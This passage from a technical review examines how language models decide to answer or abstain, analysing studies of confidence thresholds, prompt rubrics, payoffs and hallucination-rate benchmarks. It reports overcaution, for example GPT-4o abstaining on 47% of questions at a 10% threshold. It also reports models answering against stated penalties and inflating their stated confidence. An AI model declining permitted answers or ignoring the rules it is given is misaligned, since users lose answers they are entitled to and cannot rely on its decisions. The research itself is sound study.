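The estimate of GPT-4o's threshold depends heavily on which other predictors the fit includes. With confidence as the only predictor, the published coefficients give 2.746/4.871, or 56%. A larger fit that also includes the question's difficulty, topic and wording, and how closely Wikipedia articles match it, gives about 77%. The higher figure is more plausible because GPT-4o declined most of the questions. Its average confidence must have been near its accuracy of 64%, so with a threshold of 56% it would have answered most of them. But the two fits use the same data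 and differ by about 20 points, so any single figure is probably rough.

The extra predictors also help test whether a model abstains because a question looks obscure, without estimating its own chance of answering correctly. For GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times the effect of difficulty, the Wikipedia match, or any single measure of wording and topic, so apparent obscurity does not explain much of its abstention.

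### Changing the confidence signal inside a model

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence causes the choice to abstain by altering the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They took 25 questions on which the model gave its best answer a much higher probability than abstaining, and 25 on which the gap was small. They used the average difference in activations between the two groups as a "high confidence" direction, and added or subtracted it while the model answered 500 other questions.

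Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence to about 28% with no push and 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. Accuracy on answered questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7% over the same range, as the model answered questions it would otherwise have declined.

Such a push could work by changing the model's confidence in its answers or the rule that turns confidence into a decision. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67% of the effect came from a shift of confidence from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26% from a change in the decision rule.

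That split probably overstates the role of confidence. In this analysis, "confidence" is the probability of the best answer minus the probability of the abstention option, and Gemma abstains exactly when that difference is negative. The measure is therefore nearly the decision itself, and it would also rise if the model simply became more willing to answer. The researchers built the direction from the same difference. The experiment shows that a signal inside the model controls abstention, but not whether that signal is the model's estimate of *p*, its threshold, or a mixture.

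### Stated confidence and the measurement of *p*

After the first round, the researchers showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings were worse than the corrected probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.53 to 0.60 on the discrimination measure, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the probabilities. Even so, adding the ratings to the fit improved the prediction of abstention in all four models. Adding the probabilities to a fit based on the ratings helped too. In Gemma, activations recorded just before the answer contained information about later abstention that neither the ratings nor the probabilities captured.

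The measured *p* is therefore an imperfect stand-in for whatever the model uses to decide, and this distorts both estimated parameters. Suppose a model answers exactly when its internal estimate is above 70%. Its internal estimate and its measured confidence both average 64%, but the internal estimate rises by only half a percentage point, on average, for each point of measured confidence. The internal estimate then averages 70% when measured confidence is 76%. The fit would give a threshold of 76% and a gradual transition, although the real threshold is 70% and the real transition is abrupt. This error makes thresholds above the average confidence look too high and those below it look too low, which could account for part of the gap between GPT-4o's 77% and Gemma's 38%.

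The stated ratings would be a worse measure of *p*. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested eight models, including newer ones such as Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model answered and rated its confidence before learning that it would have to choose between giving the answer to a user and saying "I don't know". The ratings predicted that choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 on the discrimination scale. For models that did not reason before answering, Kumaran then removed the part of the ratings that the word probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted abstention but predicted correctness no better than chance. A threshold fitted to the stated ratings would therefore partly explain the model's decision to abstain with an early report of that same decision.

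This is a particular problem for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning usually settles the answer before the model states it, so the probability of the final word carries little information about how uncertain the model was. Researchers have not agreed on what to measure instead. A model's choices may be a better guide to its uncertainty than its self-reports. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) let models either answer a question or delegate it. In most cases, after controlling for superficial signs of difficulty, these choices followed the spread of the model's answer probabilities more closely than its stated confidence did.

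The extra information behind abstention could be how sure the model is of its probability estimate, which is confidence in Hill's sense. None of these experiments tests this, because none holds the probability fixed while varying the evidence for it.

### Fitting a stated threshold

In a final experiment, Kumaran and colleagues gave the models a threshold. They told the models to judge privately how likely their answer was to be right, to answer if that probability was above *T*%, and otherwise to choose option 5, which meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. *T* ran from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. Fitting the models' choices helps to show a model's own leaning, because the fit measures how far the model departs from a known rule. The next section covers how well models follow such instructions in general.

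The fit gives the stated threshold at which a model with a given confidence is equally likely to answer and to abstain:

*T*₅₀ = shift + scale × confidence.

A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a scale of 1 and a shift of 0. GPT-4o had a scale of 1.80 and a shift of −97.6. At 80% confidence, its indifference point is 1.80 × 80 − 97.6, or about 46%. It should answer at any stated threshold below 80%, but it abstains more often than not once the threshold passes 46%. At a stated threshold of 70%, it abstains 68% of the time according to the fitted curve, which has a policy temperature of 31 points.

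GPT-4o is too cautious at every level of confidence, since its indifference point is only 82% even when it is completely certain. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) also reports that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a stated threshold of 10%. A model following that instruction would never abstain, because the best of four options always has at least a 25% chance of being right.

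| Model | Scale | Shift | Indifference point at 80% confidence, as published | The same for a question of average difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% | Little change |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 54% | 62% |

DeepSeek answers too readily on a typical question, although Kumaran and colleagues single it out as close to the ideal. The published indifference points leave out the difficulty term, so they apply only to questions that GPT-4o got wrong in all 20 of its runs. The last column restores the term using the published coefficients, which changes DeepSeek's indifference point by about 20 points.

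The shift by itself does not measure caution, because it is the indifference point at 0% confidence, a level that cannot occur with four options, and because a steeper scale makes it more negative.

### How much of the threshold belongs to the prompt

The models' caution was not consistent across the two experiments. Gemma had by far the lowest threshold when free to abstain, but was too cautious when given a stated threshold. DeepSeek abstained the most when free to, but was too bold when given a threshold. The wording of the instructions may explain much of this. With the instructions that GPT-4o received, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and chose the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

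The prompt for free abstention was not neutral either. It told the model to be very careful, added that "It's better to be safe than sorry", and warned that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, although every question had one.

The advice about safety works like a penalty for errors, so it could raise the threshold. The false warning could instead lower *p*. If a model concludes that one question in five has no right answer, 77% confidence in an option falls to 62% (0.8 × 0.77). The first round did not include the warning, so the fit still uses 77%. A model with a real threshold of 62% would then appear to have one of 77%. When Kumaran later repeated the follow-up experiment without its cautionary clause, abstention was lower overall. The estimates therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model, and a neutral prompt might have given GPT-4o a noticeably lower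 threshold.

### Why belief and threshold are hard to separate

Even with a neutral prompt and a perfect measure of accuracy, the questions a model answers aren't enough to separate its own threshold from its overconfidence. Suppose one model answers only when it believes it has at least a 90% chance of being right, but is right only 70% of the time when it is 90% confident. Another model is calibrated and answers only when its chance is at least 70%. If the two rank their answers in the same order, they answer the same questions. Correcting confidence for accuracy, as Kumaran and colleagues did, gives both a threshold of 70%.

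In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) formalize this. If a model's estimates are too high by a constant μ, a threshold of τ has the effect of a threshold of τ − μ. In the example, the threshold of 0.9 has the effect of a threshold of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

A user who wants to know how risky the answers are can use the 70% figure for both models. A developer needs to distinguish them, because fixing the overconfident model's calibration would make it abstain until it had a real 90% chance of being right, and its coverage would fall. The same training would not change the other model, which is already well calibrated. Anyone describing the models' reluctance also needs to distinguish them, because the overconfident model applies a stricter threshold to less accurate confidence estimates.

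In Moon's experiments with small open models, 12 versions of four models abstained on more than 90% of questions on average when the prompt offered "I abstain" as a reply, whether the stated threshold was 50% or 90%. The models may not have followed the threshold, but a model that did follow it would behave the same way if it estimated that nearly all its answers had less than an even chance of being right. Moon can therefore call the behavior a failure only by comparing it with calibrated estimates, which would have supported answering 46% of the questions at the 50% threshold.

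### Supplying the probability

One way to separate belief from threshold is to tell the model its chances. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did this with predictions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. The prompt included the accuracy of a simple rule for similar cases, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. The model made a prediction, saw it again, and chose whether to act on it or escalate the case to a human. The researchers fitted a straight line to the escalation rates at different accuracies and read off the accuracy at which the model escalated half the time.

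These thresholds are more recent than those of Kumaran and colleagues, and even more varied:

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% |

A value above 100% means the fitted line stays above 50% escalation even for a rule that is always right. Model size had no consistent effect on caution. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

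The same curves can be used to estimate how accurate each model believes it is. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy figure from the prompt and looked for the stated accuracy that would have produced the same escalation rate. The models' estimates of their own accuracy, inferred this way, ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. Mixtral was the most overconfident, at 97%, and also among the most reluctant to act. Its choices alone would have partly hidden both traits, because overconfidence lowers the escalation rate and reluctance raises it.

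The method assumes that a model adopts the number in the prompt as its own belief. That is doubtful here, because the number describes a simple rule and the model has other details of the case. Moon tested the assumption more directly by showing small models their own answers, stating the probability that each was correct, and asking whether to give the answer or abstain. Versions of OLMo 3 relied mostly on the stated probability, but versions of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave it about the same weight as their own assessment. OLMo 2's choices hardly varied with the stated probability, so its fitted thresholds were not meaningful. Gambles with known odds, such as a bet on the color of the next ball drawn, would avoid some of this problem because the model has no separate estimate of the outcome. With the payoffs from the earlier example, the overconfident model would reject a known 80% chance and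 the calibrated model would accept it.

Liu and colleagues estimated a related quantity for newer models without measuring *p* at all. Their AgentAbstain test includes tasks on which a model should act and tasks on which it should abstain. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for judgments such as whether a faint tone is present, turns the abstention rates on the two kinds of task into two numbers. Let *H* be the rate where abstaining is right, *F* the rate where it is wrong, and *z* the function that converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

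*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]/2.

Here *d*′ measures how well the model distinguishes tasks it should carry out from tasks it should decline, and a positive *c* means that it leans toward acting. *d*′ ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 distinguished the tasks better than GPT-5.4 (*d*′ rose from 1.37 to 1.78) and was less reluctant to act (*c* rose from 0.13 to 0.47). These values imply that GPT-5.5 abstained on about 9% of the tasks it should have carried out, down from 21% for GPT-5.4, and on about 66% of those it should have declined, down from 71%. Anthropic's models were close to neutral, while Google's leaned furthest toward acting.

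Converting *c* into an answering threshold or an error penalty requires further assumptions, because *c* is not a probability. It also reflects both the model's threshold and its beliefs about its chance of success, so a model that overestimates its chance of completing a task will lean toward acting, just as a less cautious model does.

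## Whether models follow a threshold stated in the prompt

In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o followed the confidence threshold stated in the prompt only loosely. It abstained more as the threshold rose, but too often at every level of confidence. If models followed stated thresholds closely, their reluctance to answer would be easy to control. A hospital could set the threshold at 95% in its instructions, and a trivia app could set it at 20%.

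Moon calls a model compliant if it answers exactly when the probability it assigns to being correct, *p*, exceeds the stated threshold *t*. Because *p* is the model's own belief, an overconfident model can comply and still make many errors. Compliance is also hard to observe, since outsiders can only estimate *p*.

### Two checks that don't require knowing *p*

A tester can get around this by asking the same questions at several thresholds and looking for patterns that no compliant model could produce. Let *A*(*t*) be the set of questions that a model answers at threshold *t*. If the model complies, *A*(0.75) contains every question with *p* above 0.75, and *A*(0.5) every question with *p* above 0.5. Any *p* above 0.75 is also above 0.5, so *A*(0.75) must lie inside *A*(0.5). The same holds for any pair of thresholds, which gives two checks:

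- Coverage must not rise as *t* rises.
- A model that declines a question at one threshold must not answer it at a higher one.

The second check is stricter. Suppose a model answers question A but not B at a threshold of 0.5, and B but not A at 0.75. Its coverage is the same at both thresholds, so it passes the first check. It fails the second because declining B at 0.5 implies that *p* is at most 0.5, while answering B at 0.75 implies that *p* is above 0.75.

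A model can pass both checks without following the stated threshold. A model that always abstains will pass, as will one that ignores the prompt and always uses a threshold of 0.6. Showing compliance therefore also requires that coverage fall by about the right amount as *t* rises.

Failing a check is not quite conclusive either, because the argument holds only if *p* doesn't depend on *t*. A model that reasons for longer when the threshold is 90% might find an answer it missed at 50%. Randomness in the model's decisions can also produce reversals.

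### Open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if the prompt makes clear how errors and abstentions count. In the prompt for *t* = 0.75, they told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below 75%, and explained that an abstention would score as 75% correct. For *t* = 0, they told it never to abstain and to make its best guess.

The rubric for *t* = 0 reversed the accuracy ranking of the two OpenAI models compared earlier. GPT-5-mini's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. Its coverage therefore grew by 61.7 percentage points, while its accuracy grew by 5.8. If its other answers were about as accurate as before, GPT-5-mini got roughly 9% of the previously declined questions right, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer, so it had been declining questions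 it was much less likely to get right.

The main case study tested four frontier models from early 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The table gives their average scores per question at each error penalty *L*. The figures for the two highest thresholds are from Moon, who quotes the case study.

| Model | *L* = 1, no rubric | *L* = 1 (*t* = 0.5), with rubric | *L* = 3 (*t* = 0.75), with rubric | *L* = 9 (*t* = 0.9), with rubric |
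|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Stating the rule helped every model at *L* = 1, and the models abstained more as the threshold rose, as the first check requires. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored higher by never answering. At 0.9, Gemini 3 Pro must have answered at least a sixth of all the questions wrongly, because each error loses 9 points and its average score was −1.50.

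A negative score means that the proportion of the model's answers that were right was below *t*. It does not show that the model failed to follow the stated threshold. Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as overconfidence, but overconfidence and a low threshold can lead to the same answers, as the previous section explained.

The case study mainly tested whether scoring rules encourage developers to reduce errors. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Without a rubric, this method lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who cared about accuracy would reject it. With the rubric at *t* = 0.5, the method raised all four models' average scores by 0.03 to 0.12, and it also helped at higher thresholds. At *t* = 0, where abstaining made no sense, each model picked the better of its two answers instead,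 and accuracy rose slightly.

Moon used the same rubric on much smaller models: three training stages each of OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, all with 3 to 8 billion parameters. These 12 versions failed the first check on average, because their mean abstention rate fell by 5.5 percentage points when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9.

Moon also applied the second check, using 1,000 short factual questions and five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. The share of questions with inconsistent decisions ranged from 1.4% to 40.1% and averaged 13.5%, though these figures depend on which replies count as abstentions. The released version of OLMo 3 did worst, but it also had the most room for reversals because it abstained on about 70% of the questions at *t* = 0.75, whereas the released Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 answered about 95% of them.

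In a separate run with random sampling, Moon asked OLMo 3 each of 100 questions five times at the same threshold, and it made the same decision all five times on only 45. The main experiment used no random sampling, but when a model's decisions are this unstable, any small change to the prompt could change them, including a different threshold number. Many of the reversals may therefore reflect instability rather than a backward reading of the threshold. In either case, the model was not reliably comparing a fixed *p* with *t*.

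### Penalties and rewards instead of a threshold

An open rubric of this kind gives the model the threshold directly, but a prompt can also state only the payoffs and leave the model to work out the threshold. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* with a framework called RiskEval. They told ten models only the points for each outcome, with error penalties of up to 100. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions, and from two easier sets in science and mathematics.

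The models' abstention rates barely changed as the penalty rose. Their stated confidence didn't change much either, so rising confidence doesn't explain why they kept answering about as often.

RiskEval's main measure, policy consistency, is the share of a model's decisions that are consistent with its own stated confidence, *c*. A decision is consistent if the model answers when *c* is at least *L*/(1 + *L*) and abstains otherwise. A second measure, normalized regret, also accounts for the size of each mistake. If the penalty *L* is 10, the threshold is 0.91. A model that answers at 80% confidence has then made an inconsistent decision with a regret of 0.11, the distance between its confidence and the threshold.

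The table shows results for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Scores are divided by 1 + *L* so that they can be compared across penalties.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Actual score | Score if stated confidence had decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
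| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

GPT-5-nano answered most questions even though its average stated confidence was 51% and it needed at least 91% to answer. Its stated confidence was informative enough that using it to decide when to answer would have avoided nearly all of the loss (last column).

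High policy consistency can be misleading. Qwen3-Next Thinking has the highest policy consistency in the table but the worst score, because its confidence was so inflated that answering was often consistent with it. Low penalties also raise policy consistency, since a model that always answers is then usually consistent. Averaged over all penalties, Qwen's policy consistency is 82%.

The prompt may also have encouraged answering. After the scoring rule, it included an instruction to provide a "best answer" and state a confidence. A model could interpret this as a request to answer every question and express any doubt through the confidence figure. Wang and colleagues tried adding an instruction to use the confidence to decide whether to abstain, and it made almost no difference, but that version still included the instruction to give a best answer.

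A prompt can also offer points for abstaining. If an abstention earns *r* points, answering is worthwhile when *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *r*, which gives

*t* = (*L* + *r*)/(1 + *L*).

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, varied both *L* and *r* on 14,267 questions from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. The table shows part of their results, for prompts that also asked for the model's confidence.

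| Penalty *L* | Reward for abstaining *r* | Implied *t* | Coverage, GPT-5 mini | Coverage, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not mentioned | 0 if *r* = 0 | 88% | 70% |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 77% | 61% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 74% | 61% |
| 1 | Not mentioned | 0.5 if *r* = 0 | 85% | 68% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 69% | 62% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 65% | 61% |

Mentioning a reward for abstaining had a much larger effect than changing the size of the reward. With no penalty for wrong answers, raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.8 moves the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8, but GPT-5 mini's coverage fell by only 3 points and GPT-4o mini's didn't change. Mentioning a reward may matter partly because it specifies how an abstention is scored. Without it, the prompt could reasonably be read as counting "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

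Extreme payoffs also had less effect than they should have. Zong and colleagues asked for a best guess after each abstention to measure how many correct answers a model withheld. With a reward of 0.4 for abstaining, GPT-5 mini gave 90% of its correct answers when the penalty for a wrong answer was 1 and 91% when it was 100, even though the higher penalty put the threshold above 0.99. When abstaining earned 40 points and a correct answer only 1, abstaining always scored higher. GPT-5 mini abstained more in that case but still gave 68% of its correct answers. Every version of the prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know, and the model may have followed that instruction more than the payoffs.

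Multiplying all the payoffs by 10, 100 or 1,000 leaves *t* unchanged, and GPT-5 mini's coverage stayed between 64% and 69% across these scales. A risk-averse agent, or one with a rising cautiousness coefficient, would have abstained more as the stakes grew. But a model that hardly reacts when the penalty alone grows a hundredfold may be ignoring the size of the numbers.

### The effect of wording

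Changes in wording had much larger effects than changes in the threshold. Moon added a line to the rubric telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". At *t* = 0.75, this line raised the 12 small models' mean abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Even with no scoring rule in the prompt, it raised the rate from 4% to 54%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

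Abstention was already at 93% at the lower threshold, so it could not rise much. Four other open models abstained on only 38 to 66% of questions with the line in the prompt, so their rates could have risen much more, but they rose by at most 3.4 points.

Moon also tried other wordings of the prompt at *t* = 0.75:

| Change to the prompt | Mean abstention rate |
|---|---|
| Original rubric | 20% |
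| Rule stated as a loss of 3 points per error | 24% |
| Rule restated with the points for each outcome | 35% |
| Rule restated as "only answer if" more than 75% sure | 10% |
| Original rubric plus a request for a short reply | 9% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |

The two restatements have the same threshold, but their abstention rates differ by 25 points. Someone who tested only one wording could conclude that these models were bold or fairly cautious, depending on the wording. Asking for a short reply lowered abstention, which suggests that the "I abstain" line worked by naming abstention as an option rather than by limiting the reply's length.

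Zong and colleagues found something similar when they added five general principles to the prompt, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. With a penalty of 1 and a reward of 0.4, the principles lowered GPT-5 mini's coverage from 69% to 56%. That is about three times the effect of raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.8, although none of the principles mentions points. Removing the request for a confidence figure then lowered coverage to 25%. Perhaps a model withholds fewer answers when it can give them with a low confidence figure.

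Three of these studies tested GPT-5 mini. An instruction never to abstain cut its abstention rate from 63% to under 2%, while large changes in penalties and rewards changed the rate much less. The questions and settings differed, but the results suggest that the model follows a plain instruction to guess more readily than it calculates a threshold. Kalai and colleagues' rubric for *t* = 0 is also a plain instruction to guess, with no threshold to apply, so only their results at 0.5 and above test whether models respond to a stated threshold.

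### Answering, estimating and deciding

To follow a payoff rule, a model has to find an answer, estimate the probability that it is right, and compare that estimate with the threshold. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) separates these steps to try to find where models fail. Its multiple-choice tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the design is still useful.

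In the most extreme test, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so a model should never have answered. The models declined only 6 to 42% of a set of difficult science questions. When the researchers offered the same payoffs in a pure gamble, with four options and no question, the models declined 93 to 99% of the time. The models could evidently recognize a bad bet, but usually failed to do so when the bet was on their own answer.

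Wu and colleagues then split the task into three separate calls to the same model. The model answered the question in the first call and rated its confidence in that answer in the second. In the third, it received the confidence rating and the payoffs and decided whether to submit the answer. The table shows average scores on the science questions with a penalty of 8. Always abstaining scores 0.

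| Model | Payoffs stated in one prompt | One prompt listing the three steps | Three separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −3.21 | −3.29 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.50 | −1.76 | −0.41 |
| o3-mini | −1.74 | −1.94 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.41 | −1.68 | −0.23 |

Separate calls helped all four models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering. Listing the steps in one prompt helped only Claude. With separate calls, the models were much more likely to calculate expected values explicitly. Without that calculation, they could also be too cautious. In one sample, a model with 95% confidence declined because the penalty of 8 looked too large, although answering would have earned 0.55 points on average.

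Even with separate calls, all four models would have scored higher by always abstaining, so their confidence estimates were a problem as well as their decisions. The models were less well calibrated when the second call included the reasoning behind the answer than when it included only the chosen letter, and the better-calibrated version had the higher final score in 10 of 12 comparisons. With low penalties, separate calls slightly lowered the average score because the models declined some questions on which even a random guess would have had a positive expected score.

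Moon's test with supplied probabilities, described in the previous section, examines the last step. Moon varied both the stated chance that the model's answer was correct and the threshold in the rubric across 50 questions. At stated chances of 60 to 85%, a model should give the answer when *t* is 0.5 and withhold it when *t* is 0.9. At 20%, 40% and 95%, it should make the same decision at both thresholds.

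To measure responsiveness, Moon takes the average fall in the probability of giving the answer as *t* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the first group of cases, then subtracts the average fall in the second group. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 models averaged 0.037. A gradual transition also lowers the score, but a model with the right thresholds and a moderately gradual transition would still score about 0.22.

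The released version of OLMo 3 became more cautious as the threshold rose, but not by enough. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at stated chances of 55%, 64% and 68% when the thresholds were 50%, 75% and 90%. For Tulu 3, this indifference point fell slightly as the threshold rose. OLMo 3 provides the cleaner test because it relied mostly on the stated chance.

When Moon removed the question and the answer, leaving only the supplied probability and the rule, the average score rose to 0.18. The three versions of Tulu 3 improved from 0.03–0.05 to 0.30–0.51. As in Wu and colleagues' gamble, some models applied the rule much better when their own answer wasn't shown.

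A model can do well on this test and still not follow a threshold stated in the prompt. Two larger open models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 with the question and answer present. On ordinary questions, with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points. They could use a probability they were given, but either did not produce a usable one or did not apply the threshold to it.

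### Why the studies disagree

The clearest difference in results is between the four frontier models, which abstained more as the threshold rose, and Moon's small models, which did not. Both studies used the same rubric, so wording can't explain the difference. The questions don't explain it either, because Moon also tested the four released models on 200 questions from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, and none abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75. The difference must therefore come at least partly from the models themselves.

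Size alone is probably not enough to make a model follow a stated threshold, at least in the range that Moon could test. Two models with 32 billion parameters each abstained at nearly the same rate at all three thresholds under the original rubric. Reasoning before answering is not enough either. A reasoning version of OLMo 3 abstained on 35% of 100 questions at *t* = 0.75 and 38% at *t* = 0.9, a difference well within the margin of error. The two reasoning models in RiskEval also failed to adjust.

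It is unclear why RiskEval's models ignored the penalties when the frontier models responded to the rubric. RiskEval did not state the threshold, but a small check by Kalai and colleagues suggests that frontier models perform about as well when the rubric describes penalties as when it describes rewards for abstaining. RiskEval also used several smaller and cheaper models, asked for a best answer, and let the models express doubt through a confidence figure. Apart from adding an instruction to use confidence, Wang and colleagues did not vary these features separately, so any of them could be responsible.

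The form of abstention may also affect whether models abstain too often or answer too often. GPT-4o abstained too often in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, where abstaining was attractive because it brought advice from an all-knowing model. In Wu and colleagues' main experiment, the same model abstained by outputting the letter N after working through the problem, and it answered too often. The two experiments also measured *p* differently, so the contrast is only suggestive.

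The studies also support different conclusions. RiskEval shows that models' decisions don't match their stated confidence. But as the previous section explained, stated confidence is a poor measure of *p*, and a model could be following another internal estimate. Wu and colleagues show that the same model can decide better when it takes the steps separately, which rules out a simple inability to do the arithmetic. Moon's item-by-item check is the strongest evidence that models don't follow the threshold, because it doesn't depend on any measure of confidence, but it covers only small open models.

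The frontier models in the case study have passed only the weaker check, on coverage. Each model received the same 4,326 questions at all four thresholds, so the stricter check would only require comparing the replies question by question.

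## How deployed models answer, hedge or decline

People who use a chatbot rarely tell it how sure it must be before it answers, so its default behavior determines when it abstains. This behavior varies widely, even among models from the same company. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* tested eight deployed models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of the questions, the Gemini models on about 6%, the Claude models on 36 to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra on 63%.

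*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) then replaced the right answer with another wrong one. A model that could identify the right answer should have abstained when it was missing. But abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant only for Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, at about 11 points each. A model's general tendency to pick an option affected its abstention rate much more than whether a right option existed.

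### The AA-Omniscience test

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a broader test of factual recall. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. The models answer without a search tool.

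One question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. A second model grades the replies, marking "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and any reply that only expresses a lack of knowledge as not attempted.

The prompt instructs the model to give just the answer, but to be clear if it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. The main score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, as a percentage of all questions. This amounts to an error penalty of 1 and an answering threshold of 0.5, but the prompt includes neither number.

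The test also reports a "hallucination rate":

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

It is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get fully right. The table shows results from autumn 2026 on version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out questions that had become too easy.

| Model and reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |
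| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | About 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
| LFM3-1.7B | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |

The GPT figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and those for Opus 5.5 and for Carbon at high effort from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The other figures come from its results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The figure for Fable 5.2 follows from its accuracy of 79% and net score of 67, which imply that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, or 12 of the 21 in every hundred that it did not get right.

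Artificial Analysis has published some of the questions, so developers could train on them. Such training has probably not distorted the results much, because scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

### Why the hallucination rate is not a threshold

Gemini 4 Argon may require much higher confidence than GPT-6.2 Astra before it answers, but its rate of 4% can't establish this. Suppose two perfectly calibrated models both answer when *p* is above 0.5. Each has *p* = 1 on 60 of 100 questions, and they differ only in how good their guesses are on the other 40.

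| | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Answering threshold | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *p* on the 40 uncertain questions | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Right | 60 | 84 |
| Wrong | 0 | 16 |
| Declined | 40 | 0 |
| Hallucination rate | 0% | 100% |
| Net score | 60 | 68 |

N answers the 40 uncertain questions and gets 24 right. The hallucination rate excludes those 24, leaving only the 16 wrong answers. N therefore has the worst possible rate but the better net score, even though both models follow the same rule. M's rate also provides little information about its threshold, since M would give the same answers with a threshold of 0.2 or 0.95.

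The rate is also a poor guide to how often a reader will encounter an error. The next table compares Fable 5.2 with two models from the original version of the test. The accuracies and rates are published figures, and the other values are calculated from them. The last column excludes partially correct answers.

| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones |
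|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 57% | 13% |
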